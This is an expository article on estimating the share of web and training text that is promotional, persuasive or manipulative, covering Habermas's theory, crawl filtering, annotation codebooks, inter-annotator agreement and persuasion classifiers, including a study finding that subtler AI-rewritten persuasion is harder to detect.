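# Measuring how much web text is persuasive, promotional or manipulative

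## The claim that human text is already strategic, and the data used to test it

The public web holds encyclopedia articles, forum answers and bus timetables, but also product pages, campaign appeals, fake reviews and pages that exist only to attract search traffic. Researchers in linguistics, computer science and communication studies have tried to estimate how much of the web is meant to sell, persuade or deceive, usually by labelling a sample of pages and counting the labels. Their estimates are relevant to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train these models largely on web text. They also bear on an older dispute in philosophy and social theory about whether people use language to understand one another or always to compete for money, standing or power.

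That dispute has mostly proceeded without measurements. Web archives now make some measurements possible, but researchers must first decide what counts as strategic text and how much of it there must be for the claim to be true.

### Communicative and strategic speech

The distinction comes from Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, who set it out in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). In communicative action, people coordinate their plans by reaching an agreement that each of them accepts freely and for reasons. In strategic action, each person pursues their own goal and tries to influence the others to achieve it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains the difference in terms of why the other person cooperates. If A acts strategically, A appeals to B's desires and fears, and B cooperates to avoid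 a threat or collect a reward, whether or not B thinks A's project is worthwhile.

Suppose a friend warns a driver that it is snowy in Chicago (the example sentence is from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*). The driver can ask how the friend knows, and the friend owes an answer. If the driver slows down, it is because the warning seems right. Strategic action can be just as ordinary. An introduction to Habermas from Tufts University gives the example of threatening or paying someone to do what one wants. An employer who offers double pay for a Sunday shift is acting strategically, and everyone in the conversation knows it.

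Habermas paid more attention to concealed strategic action, in which at least one party has a purpose they know they could not admit without putting their success at risk, while at least one other party assumes that everyone is acting honestly. Baxter (2011), in *Basic Concepts in Habermas's Theory of Communicative Action*, gives the example of a person who asks for a loan without disclosing what the money is for. The request looks like an honest appeal that the lender can weigh, and it may succeed only while the lender sees it that way. A lecture text from ATLAS.ti, a maker of qualitative data analysis software, adds a variant in which the person acting is also unaware of the deception. This variant is a problem for anyone labelling web pages, since even a candid writer could not report it.

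On Habermas's account, a listener can challenge the snow warning because a speaker who seeks understanding makes three claims at once: that the statement is true, that it is appropriate to make it here, and that the speaker means it. Baxter illustrates this with the remark that a colleague's book depends on five factual errors. A listener can dispute the errors, object that a party for the book's publication is the wrong place to list them, or suspect that the speaker is merely jealous.

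Trying to change someone's mind is therefore not strategic in itself. People in communicative action often try to persuade each other, and Habermas rules out influence that works independently of the force of the reasons. Having a goal doesn't make speech strategic either, because communicative action is also goal-directed. A dermatologist's web page urging readers to have a changing mole examined is meant to get them to act, but it can still be communicative. A count that treated all persuasive writing as strategic would be too high by Habermas's standard.

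The distinction gives two working categories for documents. In strategic text, the writer mainly aims to produce an effect in the reader that serves the writer, whether or not the reader would agree on reflection. In communicative text, the writer mainly aims at shared understanding and leaves the matter open to reasoned challenge. These categories fit documents imperfectly, because Habermas generally used the terms for interactions between people, and someone reading a web page can rarely ask the writer for reasons and get an answer. Classifying a page also depends heavily on judging which aim is the main one, since many pages inform and sell in the same paragraph.

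### The objection from power and interest

Some of Habermas's best-known opponents doubt that any speech is free of power or interest. The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault said in a January 1984 interview that no society could exist without relations of power, meaning the ways people try to determine how others behave. He dismissed the hope of dissolving such relations in "the utopia of a perfectly transparent communication" and wanted instead to keep domination to a minimum. *A minimum of domination* (Freyenhagen, 2026) quotes the passage at length.

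Foucault's notion of power is broad and does not imply manipulation. Freyenhagen stresses that Foucault distinguished power from domination. Power relations are strategic games between people who keep some freedom to resist, evade or reverse them, whereas in a state of domination the relation has become more or less fixed. The friend's snow warning can belong to a strategic game in Foucault's sense, because the friend is trying to affect how the driver behaves. In Habermas's sense, the same warning is a model of communicative action. Some of the apparent disagreement between them is over the word "strategic", so anyone counting strategic text has to choose one meaning before starting.

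The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1991) argued that linguistic exchange is also an economic exchange, in which a speaker brings linguistic capital to a market and can earn a material or symbolic profit. Utterances are meant to be understood, but they also serve as signs of wealth and authority. An accent or a well-placed technical term can win a speaker attention whatever the merits of the argument, and Bourdieu thought that speakers often pursue such profit without knowing it. Susen (2013), in *Bourdieusian Reflections on Language*, contrasts this view directly with that of Habermas. From Bourdieu's standpoint, what looks like a claim to validity is also a claim to legitimacy, and its success depends on the speaker's social position.

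Bourdieu thought that language rarely works as a *pure* instrument of communication, which is a weaker claim than his reputation suggests. A physics lecturer who enjoys sounding clever is not communicating purely, but may still be mainly trying to explain physics. Someone could accept everything Bourdieu wrote about symbolic profit and still classify most lecture notes as communicative.

Habermas gave a different kind of reply, arguing that strategic speech depends on communicative speech. A lie, for example, works only if the hearer takes it as a sincere statement of fact. If nobody ever spoke in order to be understood and believed, liars would have nothing to imitate. According to the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, most commentators think Habermas failed to establish this dependence, partly because he built the conclusion into his definitions.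 Uwe Steinhoff argues that the dependence runs the other way, while Joseph Heath offers a separate argument that strategic action alone cannot account for language use. Habermas's reply concerns which kind of speech depends on the other, not how common either is, so it could be true even if the web were almost entirely advertising.

Habermas would not have been much surprised by such a web, either. *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962) describes modern public debate as a poor imitation of what it had once been, easily manipulated by states, companies and interest groups with public relations techniques. He also accepted that markets run on strategic action, and he did not intend his ideal as a prediction of how people would actually communicate.

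### Three versions of the claim

The claim that human text is strategic has at least three versions, and people switch between them. The universal version is that all text is strategic, the majority version is that most of it is, and the large-share version is only that a substantial part is, perhaps well under half.

If the universal version were an ordinary generalisation, it would require a share of 100 percent, and one non-strategic text, such as a tide table, would refute it. Its defenders do not usually treat it that way. They can answer that a harbour authority published the tide table to attract boats or to assert its authority over the harbour, and that someone who anonymously corrects an encyclopedia article gets the satisfaction of being right. These answers may be true. But if any interest on the writer's part makes a text strategic, and every writer has some interest, then the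 share is 100 percent by definition. In this form, the universal version is a thesis about what language is, and no sample of pages could contradict it.

The other versions do predict something. Let *p* be the prevalence of strategic text, meaning its true share of some defined body of text:

*p* = (amount of strategic text) ÷ (amount of all text)

The majority version then predicts that *p* is greater than 0.5. The large-share version predicts that *p* is at least some threshold *t*, so it can't be tested until someone specifies *t*. A reliable estimate of 30 percent would refute the majority version, but it would support the large-share version if *t* is one fifth and refute it if *t* is one third. Researchers have to set the threshold before the count, because afterwards almost any figure can look large to someone who expected a large one.

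Both predictions also need a category that excludes some pages. The word "mainly" allows this. For example, it excludes a tide table whose publisher vaguely hopes for more visitors, because attracting them is not the page's main purpose. Both predictions also need a body of text, and for web text the usual choice is Common Crawl. Whether any count of web pages can settle a claim about human text in general is a separate question.

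### From web page to training text

Common Crawl is a small non-profit, founded in 2007, that collects web pages and makes them freely available. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), the archive goes back to 2008 and had passed 9.5 petabytes by early 2024 (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The founders wanted to give researchers and small companies the sort of data that only firms like Google could otherwise gather. Since OpenAI published its GPT-3 model in 2020, the archive has become one of the main sources of training data for language models. It covers only part of the web and is not a representative sample.

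Common Crawl deliberately curates very little. For example, it leaves in hate speech because some of its users study it. This makes the archive useful for measuring manipulative text but less suitable for training models, so developers generally train on filtered versions. A live web page usually goes through four steps before it becomes part of a pretraining corpus, the large body of text on which a model first learns.

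A program called a crawler first fetches the page. The process is almost entirely automatic. The Mozilla Foundation reports that the crawler prioritizes domains that other sites link to often.

The next step is to run the pages through extraction software designed to keep the main text. A raw page is mostly code, and it also contains menus, cookie notices and footers. Much display advertising never reaches this step because browsers load it separately from the page. The promotional text that researchers find in a crawl is therefore mostly the page's own text, such as a hotel's description of its rooms.

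The third step is filtering, in which rules or trained programs remove pages, for example because they are in the wrong language, are very short, or resemble pages the developer considers poor. In early 2024 the Mozilla Foundation judged that the filters behind popular versions of Common Crawl were simplistic and that much of the filtering targeted pornography and leftover boilerplate such as menu items. A sales pitch in clean, grammatical English could easily pass such a filter.

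Deduplication removes copies, such as a press release posted on two hundred news sites or a blender description used by fifty shops. Software compares pages, or fingerprints computed from short runs of their words, and keeps one or a few copies. Developers differ in the order and strictness with which they apply these steps. Because promotional text is often copied, its measured share of a crawl can be quite different before and after deduplication.

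The final result is measured in tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads, typically a word or part of one. A common word such as "price" may be a single token, while a rarer word is split into several. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a language model as an algorithm that predicts a probable next token from the tokens before it. In pretraining, the model makes these predictions over a very large corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions.

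Counting tokens can give a very different result from counting pages, because pages vary so much in length. Imagine a crawl of 1,000 pages, in which 300 are product pages of 200 tokens each and 700 are articles of 1,000 tokens each. Product pages make up 30 percent of the pages but only 60,000 of the 760,000 tokens, or about 8 percent. The first figure describes what a person browsing at random would see, while the second describes a model's training data. The claim that most human text is strategic could well be true of pages and false of tokens.

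The mix of text in a corpus matters to people who train models because a model gets the most practice at continuing the most common kinds of text, and a junk token takes as much computing time as a useful one. The Mozilla Foundation warns that hate speech left in training data might lead to harmful outputs, and it is reasonable to have a similar worry about sales copy and propaganda. Developers train their models further after pretraining, for instance on examples of good answers, and this changes how the models behave. So a corpus with 20 percent promotional text need not produce a chatbot whose output is 20 percent promotional. To find out how much the mix affects behavior, developers have to vary it and test the resulting models. They need to know the mix to vary it deliberately, and to tell whether a new filter has removed the advertising or the product reviews.

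Billions of web pages are too many for people to read, so researchers use text classifiers, programs that take in a piece of text and return a label. Stoltz and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known exercise, deciding whether a movie review is positive or negative. Classifiers are usually scored on accuracy, the share of labels that are correct. To build a classifier for promotional text, researchers typically have people label some thousands of pages, then train a program to reproduce those labels on new pages. They can also give a large language model the written labeling rules and have it label pages directly.

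Accuracy can be misleading when the category is rare. If 5 percent of pages are manipulative, a program that labels every page "not manipulative" is right 95 percent of the time but finds none of the manipulative pages. A program that scores well on somebody else's test, such as sorting movie reviews, may also do badly on supplement shops. Stoltz and colleagues argue that social scientists cannot altogether avoid checking a computational measure after they have applied it. Results also depend on the written rules that the human labellers followed. If one team's rules count a university's admissions page as promotion and another team's rules do not, the two teams will report different shares of the same crawl, even if both classifiers work perfectly.

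## Deciding what counts as promotional, persuasive or manipulative

Research teams classify university course descriptions differently, and both decisions are defensible. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by format with a scheme called WebOrganizer, whose "Product Page" category includes university course descriptions. In *Analyzing the unrestricted web*, Skantsi and Laippala (2023) labelled 10,754 Finnish web texts and put descriptions of a course's contents under informational description, the same heading as encyclopedia articles.

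Researchers use a codebook to define what counts as promotional, persuasive or manipulative. It contains the rules that human or automated annotators follow when they assign labels. Codebooks can differ in where they set the boundaries of a category and in what kind of thing they label.

### Aim, technique, effect and source

A label can describe the writer's aim, the techniques in the text, the effect on readers, or the source that published it. Suppose a mattress company's website has ten pages. Seven are product pages. Four of these use effusive phrases such as "life-changing sleep", and the other three give only measurements, materials and prices. Two more pages explain how to remove stains and don't mention the company's products. The last is a recall notice, which warns in alarming terms that a heated mattress pad can catch fire.

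All ten pages are commercial if classified by source, but only seven are if classified by aim, because the stain guides and the recall notice are not mainly there to sell. Classifying by technique gives five, because the four gushing product pages and the recall notice use emotive language. Classifying by effect might give two, if only two of the pages ever changed what a visitor bought, but nobody could find that out by reading them.

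Annotators usually judge a text's aim or technique. For *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), they judged whether the text showed an intent to persuade, regardless of whether it persuaded them. *An Unsupervised Domain-Independent Framework for Automated Detection of Persuasion Tactics in Text* (2019) likewise covers only the attempt to persuade, not whether the audience is persuaded.

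It makes sense to leave effects out of the definition, because how persuasive a message is depends on who reads it, and a web crawl doesn't record who reads each page. In *PVP* (2025), annotators rated how persuasive they found messages presented with images, and their agreement was barely above chance. They agreed more closely on "Do not swim in deep water" than on "Save on food expenses".

Source labels take little work, since one decision about an outlet can label thousands of articles. But they can be wrong for individual articles, such as football results from a state news agency. *Multilingual Multifaceted Understanding of Online News* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which this kind of labelling encouraged a program to recognise the outlet instead of the propaganda.

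The claim that human text is strategic depends on the writer's aim. Techniques and sources are evidence about that aim, and sometimes the only evidence.

### Promotion, propaganda and search spam

Text is promotional if its main purpose is to sell or advance a product, service, organisation or person. It is persuasive if it is meant to change what readers believe or do, by fair or unfair means. The two categories overlap, but text can belong to one without the other. A plumber's page that gives only a phone number, a service area and a list of prices is promotional, though little on it is meant to change anyone's mind. A newspaper column against a new motorway is persuasive but doesn't promote anything for sale.

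Most promotional text is also strategic, because the seller wants the sale whether or not the buyer would agree on reflection. Even a completely honest seller can want this. Persuasive text is more mixed, since the writer of the motorway column, for example, may want readers to weigh the reasons.

Propaganda is persuasive text, true or false, that a state, party or organised movement puts out to move public opinion towards its political goals. Researchers often use the word more loosely, and Piskorski and colleagues note that work on detecting persuasion overlaps heavily with work on detecting propaganda. Some researchers classify propaganda by rhetorical device, such as loaded language. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) instead groups tweets about Russia's war on Ukraine by the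 writer's apparent aim, with categories such as "Confuse and Distract".

Search spam consists of pages made to rank in search engines rather than to serve visitors. A page that repeats "cheap flights Lisbon" forty times is written mainly for a ranking program and may not persuade anyone. It still counts as strategic, because its owner profits from the visit even if the visitor learns nothing. A count of persuasive text would therefore miss some strategic text.

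### What makes persuasion manipulative

Manipulative text is persuasive text that works by deception, hidden purpose or pressure that bypasses the reader's judgement. The definition has several parts because philosophers have not found a single feature that all manipulation shares. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, begins by observing that manipulation gets people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Good advice can do that too, so a definition needs a further condition.

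One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason, as when an advertiser repeats a brand name until it feels familiar and therefore trustworthy. But a lot of manipulation relies on the victim's ability to reason. A shop that posts fake five-star reviews expects buyers to make the sensible inference that a product many people liked is probably good. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophy paper, says that counterexamples have severely weakened the bypassing account.

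Fake reviews fit better with the idea that manipulation is trickery, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes as the most influential account, though it rejects this one too. On this view, manipulators try to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulators themselves think is a mistake. This leaves out some cases that many people would call manipulative. For example, a marketer who tests fifty headlines and keeps whichever sells the most may have no idea why the winning headline works, and no opinion on whether readers are making a mistake.

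A third account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists ways a man called Irving might get Tonya to do what he wants. Some of them, such as nagging her or threatening to sulk, involve no trickery. A web equivalent is a pop-up that visitors can close only by clicking "No thanks, I enjoy paying full price". However, Irving might also make Tonya doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his advice, and she may feel no pressure when he does. According to the entry, some people may not accept every item on the list as manipulation.

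A definition that combines deception, hidden purpose and pressure covers more of these cases than any single account does, but it is hard to apply in practice. Annotators can usually see pressure in the text, but they often can't see deception, because a fake review and a genuine one can be identical word for word. A count of manipulative pages based only on reading them will therefore probably overstate pressure relative to deception.

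### Four codebooks in use

The oldest of the four approaches comes from linguistics. The Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE) contains nearly 50,000 web texts sorted into registers, which are kinds of text defined by their situation and purpose. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) lists the eight main ones: Narrative, Opinion, How-to, Interactive discussion, Informational description, Lyrical, Spoken, and Informational persuasion. Other teams have since extended this approach. In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) automatically applied register labels to a corpus of several trillion tokens.

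TurkuNLP, a language technology group at the University of Turku in Finland, publishes a version of the rules in its *Web register annotation guidelines*. Annotators work down a list of questions. After setting aside songs, speech and discussion forums, they decide whether a text's purpose is to narrate events, give instructions, describe information, "express OPINIONS" or, last, present "FACTS WITH INTENT TO PERSUADE or MARKET". Opinion covers reviews, opinion blogs, sermons and advice. The last category, Informational Persuasion, covers descriptions with intent to sell, editorials, and texts that promote things like hotels or football games.

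Neither register matches persuasive text as defined above. Sermons are usually meant to change what people believe or do, but they fall under Opinion, as did one subregister of advertisements in the original CORE scheme. A researcher who reports the share of Informational Persuasion as "the share of persuasive text" leaves out both the sermons and those advertisements. TurkuNLP's *Description with intent to sell* is also broader than its name suggests. It requires overt marketing but no mention of money, and it includes book blurbs even when they are library recommendations, which promote a book in a sense, but hardly for gain.

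WebOrganizer has 24 formats, and Wettig and colleagues had a large language model choose the one that best described a page's "style, purpose and origin". Four of them matter most here:

- **Product Page** typically has descriptions and promotions for a product or service.
- **Spam / Ads** covers spam, keyword stuffing and short ads, as well as pages with "no apparent purpose".
- **News (Org.)** covers press releases and blog posts by companies, universities, government agencies and non-profits.
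- **About (Org.)** is an organisation's description of itself, which "may contain self-promotion".

The last two depend on who published the page, so they mix sober announcements with sales talk. Spam / Ads mixes deliberate spam with pages that are broken or pointless. Wettig and colleagues designed the formats to help choose training data, and merged some categories that were hard for the model to distinguish. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the boundaries partly follow what a model can recognise from a page's text and address.

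Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, trained small language models to rate documents on 18 properties, using a rubric of about 8,000 words. One property is commercial bias, or how far commercial interests affect a document's objectivity and usefulness. It has five levels, each with examples:

- **None:** academic papers, objective journalism.
- **Minimal:** a balanced product review.
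- **Moderate:** a company blog with useful information, or sponsored content of real value.
- **Heavy:** marketing articles disguised as information, or heavily biased product comparisons.
- **Pure marketing:** sales pages and advertising copy.

Annotators consider the tone, whether the main purpose is to inform or to sell, whether the text mentions drawbacks and alternatives, and how openly it pushes the reader to act. A scale suits the many pages that both inform and sell, but this one doesn't cover political persuasion, so a party manifesto could score "none". Search spam is covered by a separate property, information density, with keyword-stuffed articles as an example of the lowest level.

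The fourth codebook is a list of persuasion techniques. Piskorski and colleagues prepared it in 2023 for a task at SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams build programs to analyse the same texts. It has 23 techniques in six families:

- **Attack on Reputation**, such as name-calling or guilt by association.
- **Justification**, such as appeals to authority, popularity, values or fear.
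- **Distraction**, such as refuting a false version of the opponent's argument.
- **Simplification**, such as presenting only two options when there are more.
- **Call**, such as slogans.
- **Manipulative Wording**, such as loaded language or exaggeration.

Annotators mark the exact words in which a technique occurs, so an article can contain dozens of labels or none. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this scheme with 25 techniques, including appeal to pity and false equivalence.

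Many of the techniques can be fair, even though one family has "manipulative" in its name. A doctor who repeats a warning uses Repetition, and a campaigner who says that a law would betray a country's commitment to equality is appealing to values. The list also doesn't cover plain selling, such as a page that says "Oak table, £400, free delivery".

### Six hard cases

Under the published wording, six kinds of page that are hard to classify would get roughly the following labels, though a trained annotator might label some of them differently. The writer of an affiliate review earns a commission when readers buy through its links.

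| Page | CORE register | WebOrganizer format | propella-1 commercial bias | SemEval techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's "about" page | Informational Description, plus Informational Persuasion if it seeks donations | About (Org.) | None or minimal | Often Appeal to Values |
| Accurate product specification | Informational Persuasion in a shop, otherwise Informational Description | Product Page or Structured Data | None or minimal | None |
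| Press release | Narrative (news report), sometimes plus Informational Persuasion | News (Org.) | Moderate or heavy from a company, often none from a ministry | Varies |
| Signed op-ed | Informational Persuasion | Nonfiction Writing | None | Usually several |
| Affiliate review | Opinion (review) | User Review, Listicle or Product Page | Minimal to heavy | Often Exaggeration |
| Scientific abstract | Informational Description (research article) | Academic Writing | None | Usually none |

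The charity's page is promotional by the definition used here because its main purpose is to advance an organisation, but a researcher who looked only for commercial bias would miss it. The product specification may contain only true measurements and still be there entirely to sell a drill. Whether it counts as promotion depends on whether the annotator considers the text alone or also the shop it appears in.

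Press releases are hard to classify because they are written to look like news. Skantsi and Laippala classify bulletins from ministries and communities as news reports. Under TurkuNLP's *News report* rules, a text that also urges readers to attend an event gets a second label for persuasion, but a release announcing a new phone in neutral prose might not.

How an op-ed is classified depends a lot on the author's job. The TurkuNLP guidelines put an editorial by a professional writer under Informational Persuasion, but an opinion blog, typically by an amateur, under Opinion. Two writers could make the same argument about a tax, both hoping to change votes, and have their texts assigned to different registers.

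Affiliate reviews are hard to recognize as commercial from extracted text. Skantsi and Laippala treat a site that only reviews products, without selling them directly, as a review site. An affiliate review is commercial because it earns a commission, which is usually evident only from the links. Wettig and colleagues point out that hyperlinks are not visible in the extracted text. Unless the writer discloses the commission in words, the review looks to an annotator like one written by an enthusiastic customer.

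All four codebooks classify scientific abstracts as non-promotional, because an abstract's main purpose is normally to report what the researchers did. Scientists also want citations and grants, and some oversell their findings, in which case an annotator could mark an exaggeration. But anyone who counts abstracts as strategic just because their writers have careers is making the universal version of the claim, that all text is strategic.

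### One page under all four codebooks

A water-filter company might publish a 600-word blog post whose first 450 words explain, accurately, how lead gets from old pipes into tap water and how to test for it. The company then reports that nine in ten parents it surveyed are worried about their water, and that a paediatrician recommends its filter. It tells readers they can "filter your water or gamble with your child's health", and ends the post with a 20 percent discount for orders placed by Sunday.

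Under the register guidelines, this page is probably a Description with Intent to Sell. TurkuNLP gave that label to a similar page, a website-building company's list of reasons to have a website. An annotator who gave more weight to the first 450 words could choose Informational Description or use both labels.

WebOrganizer would most likely label the post News (Org.), a category that includes company blogs. A researcher who measured promotion by adding up the Product Page and Spam / Ads categories would leave it out.

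A company blog post that gives useful information but is also marketing disguised as information falls between moderate and heavy on the commercial bias scale. If the researcher counts only pages rated heavy or above, whether the post is included depends on one annotator's borderline judgment.

A SemEval annotator would mark only a few phrases on the page: the survey as an appeal to popularity, the paediatrician as an appeal to authority, and the line about gambling as both a false dilemma and an appeal to fear. The Sunday deadline is arguable, because the closest technique, Appeal to Time, covers arguments that the time has come for some action. If the marked phrases total 60 words, the post could add 600 words, 60 words or none to a count of strategic text weighted by length.

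None of the four codebooks would establish whether the post is manipulative, because that depends on whether the company surveyed any parents, whether it paid the paediatrician, and whether the discount ends on Sunday.

### How often people agree

If two careful people apply the same codebook to the same page and choose different labels, the share they report depends partly on who did the labelling. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of labels that match, but this can look high by luck. If two annotators each flag a random 10 percent of pages, they will agree on 82 percent of them, mostly by both leaving a page unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

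kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the two annotators matched on 88 percent of pages and chance alone would produce 82 percent, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Correcting for chance matters for persuasion labels. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), people checked labels for persuasion, deception and coercion in transcripts of AI agents interacting. Pairs of annotators matched more often in one part of the task than in the other (76 percent of judgements against 68 percent), but kappa was lower in that part (0.14 against 0.27).

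Krippendorff's alpha works on a similar principle and can handle more than two annotators. Krippendorff suggested a minimum of 0.667, which few labels for persuasion come close to reaching. *The GINCO Training Dataset for Web Genre Identification of Documents* (Kuzman, Rupnik and Ljubešić, 2022) reports agreement above that minimum for 24 categories of Slovenian web text, and also gives figures for CORE.

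| What annotators labelled | Agreement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenian web texts, 24 genres | alpha 0.71 | Kuzman and colleagues |
| CORE texts, 8 main registers | alpha 0.66 | Kuzman and colleagues |
| CORE texts, all subregisters | alpha 0.53 | Kuzman and colleagues |
| Tweets, propaganda techniques | alpha 0.59 | Stähelin and colleagues |
| News articles, 23 persuasion techniques | alpha 0.34 | Piskorski and colleagues |
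| Tweets, propaganda intents | alpha 0.31 | Stähelin and colleagues |
| Messages with images, persuasiveness | kappa near 0 | *PVP* |

Training helps annotators agree on a text's register. Four crowd workers labelled each CORE text, and at least three of them agreed on the main register for only 69 percent of texts. For almost half of the texts, no majority agreed on a subregister. Skantsi and Laippala used annotators with a background in linguistics, who agreed on the main register about 83 percent of the time before they discussed any differences. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the crowd workers counted as agreeing only when at least three of the four chose the same register.

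Kuzman and colleagues improved agreement in another way, by telling annotators to look for concrete features of the language as well as the text's purpose. The CORE team had left such features out of its instructions. Including them makes labels more consistent, but perhaps by turning a question about purpose into one about style. One of the two annotators had written the scheme. They disagreed completely on 8 percent of texts, most often because a text had features of many genres or of none.

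The news figure of 0.34 comes from before experienced curators reviewed the labels. Agreement was 0.42 among the better half of annotators, and 0.59 between the two curators of the Italian articles. The task is demanding because annotators have to find the relevant words in the text and then choose among 23 techniques. The 2026 Slavic study found that techniques such as changing the subject and slightly distorting an opponent's position were especially hard to spot, because annotators had to remember what had come earlier in the debate. To catch deliberate vagueness, they had to notice that something was missing.

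Stähelin and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether intent is harder to label than technique. On propaganda tweets from the same collection, agreement was 0.31 for their intent-based scheme and 0.59 for an older technique-based one. They report that annotators often disagreed because several intents were plausible at once. One tweet received three votes for delegitimising an opponent, two for shifting blame and two for distorting reality. The comparison is imperfect because the two schemes were applied to partly different tweets, and the older scheme's designers had a language model suggest labels for people to check, which tends to raise agreement by itself.

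Intent is probably harder to label than format because annotators have to infer it, often from facts that aren't on the page, such as a reviewer's commission. They can recognize a format from visible features, such as a price, a list of ingredients or the word "Abstract", and point to these when they disagree. Writers also have more than one intent. According to AcaWiki's *Believe me—We can do this! Annotating persuasive acts in blog text*, annotators of blog posts confused opinion with persuasion and could not always tell whether the blogger meant to persuade anyone. They also struggled to decide whether "smoking is bad for your health" was aimed at a reader's beliefs or attitudes.

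Selling is probably easier to recognise than most other intents, since sellers usually want readers to know that something is for sale. If so, counts of product pages should be more reliable than counts of hidden persuasion, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

Wettig and colleagues (WebOrganizer) and Idahl and colleagues (propella-1) measured agreement with language models instead of people. Wettig and colleagues' main labelling model was confident about the format of 79 percent of pages and the topic of 86 percent. Even on pages where it was confident about the format, about 3 percent of its labels changed when they shuffled the order of the categories and examples. Idahl and colleagues compared their models with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 3,000 documents, and they warn that models can make the same mistakes. For example, two models might both mistake the water filter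 post for public health advice, which would raise the agreement score.

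## Classifiers for persuasive intent and technique

Automatic persuasion detection can mean deciding whether a passage tries to persuade, naming the techniques it uses, or judging which of two passages is more persuasive. To estimate how much web text is persuasive, researchers need a yes-or-no answer for every passage. They can get one from technique labels by counting any passage with at least one technique as persuasive. They can't get one from a comparison, because both passages or neither might be persuasive.

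### Building and testing a classifier

Building a classifier begins with passages that people have labelled. For their Slavic corpus, Piskorski and colleagues collected 222 documents from Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram posts. Two annotators marked the persuasion techniques in each document, and a curator corrected the results. The team divided the 4,984 Bulgarian sentences into 3,138 for training, 1,346 for validation and 500 for testing.

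Piskorski and colleagues labelled sentences with an encoder, a language model that converts a passage into numbers representing its content and is used to classify text rather than write it. The encoder had already learned general patterns of language from unlabelled text. They fine-tuned it by training it further on labelled sentences, which adjusted its weights so that its predictions came closer to the annotators' labels. They went through the training sentences 60 times, kept the version that scored best on the validation sentences, and tested it on the 500 test sentences, where a model that had only memorised its training sentences would do badly.

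Researchers can skip this training by prompting a large language model instead. This is called zero-shot classification if the prompt contains no labelled examples. Researchers still need a labelled test set to measure how often the model is right.

A fine-tuned classifier typically gives each label a confidence score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the label applies. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights sentences it classifies as using persuasion techniques and lets users adjust the threshold with a slider. Lowering the threshold highlights more sentences, including more false alarms. In a prevalence study, the choice of threshold would raise or lower the reported share of persuasive text.

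Most studies summarise the test results as F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged passages that belong to the category. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of passages in the category that the classifier flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and what counts as a good score depends on the share of test passages that are persuasive. If half are persuasive, a program that always answers yes has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. If only 5 percent are persuasive, the same program scores about 0.10. When a classifier identifies many techniques, researchers report an average F1. Macro F1 gives every technique equal weight, however rare, while micro F1 pools all the decisions, so common techniques affect the score most.

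Researchers often deliberately change the proportion of persuasive examples in their data. Most of the tweets and news articles used for *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) contained no persuasion techniques, so the researchers discarded many of these examples to balance the two classes. Balancing can help a model learn, but a score on balanced data doesn't show how many false alarms the model would raise on the original data.

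### Detecting persuasion at all

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, tested yes-or-no detection of persuasion with a benchmark called Persuaficial. For English, they used three existing datasets: news articles from SemEval, posts on X by diplomats and government authorities, and arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. They took 500 passages labelled persuasive and 500 labelled non-persuasive from each dataset.

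Four language models then produced new versions of every persuasive passage: a paraphrase, a rewrite with subtler persuasion, a rewrite with stronger persuasion, and a new persuasive text written freely from a neutral one-sentence summary. The same models also served as detectors, with no training for the task. The table gives F1 for two of these detectors. The scores for rewritten and freely written texts are averages over the four models that wrote them.

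| Source of the texts | Detector | Human-written | Subtler | Stronger | Written freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| News | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Diplomats' posts | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Diplomats' posts | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ChangeMyView | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
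| ChangeMyView | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference to F1. Across all detectors and sources, F1 was about 10 percent higher for freely written AI texts than for human ones, and about 20 percent lower for the subtler versions. The same pattern appeared in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. AI-written persuasion is therefore harder to detect when someone asks the model to tone it down, but not in general.

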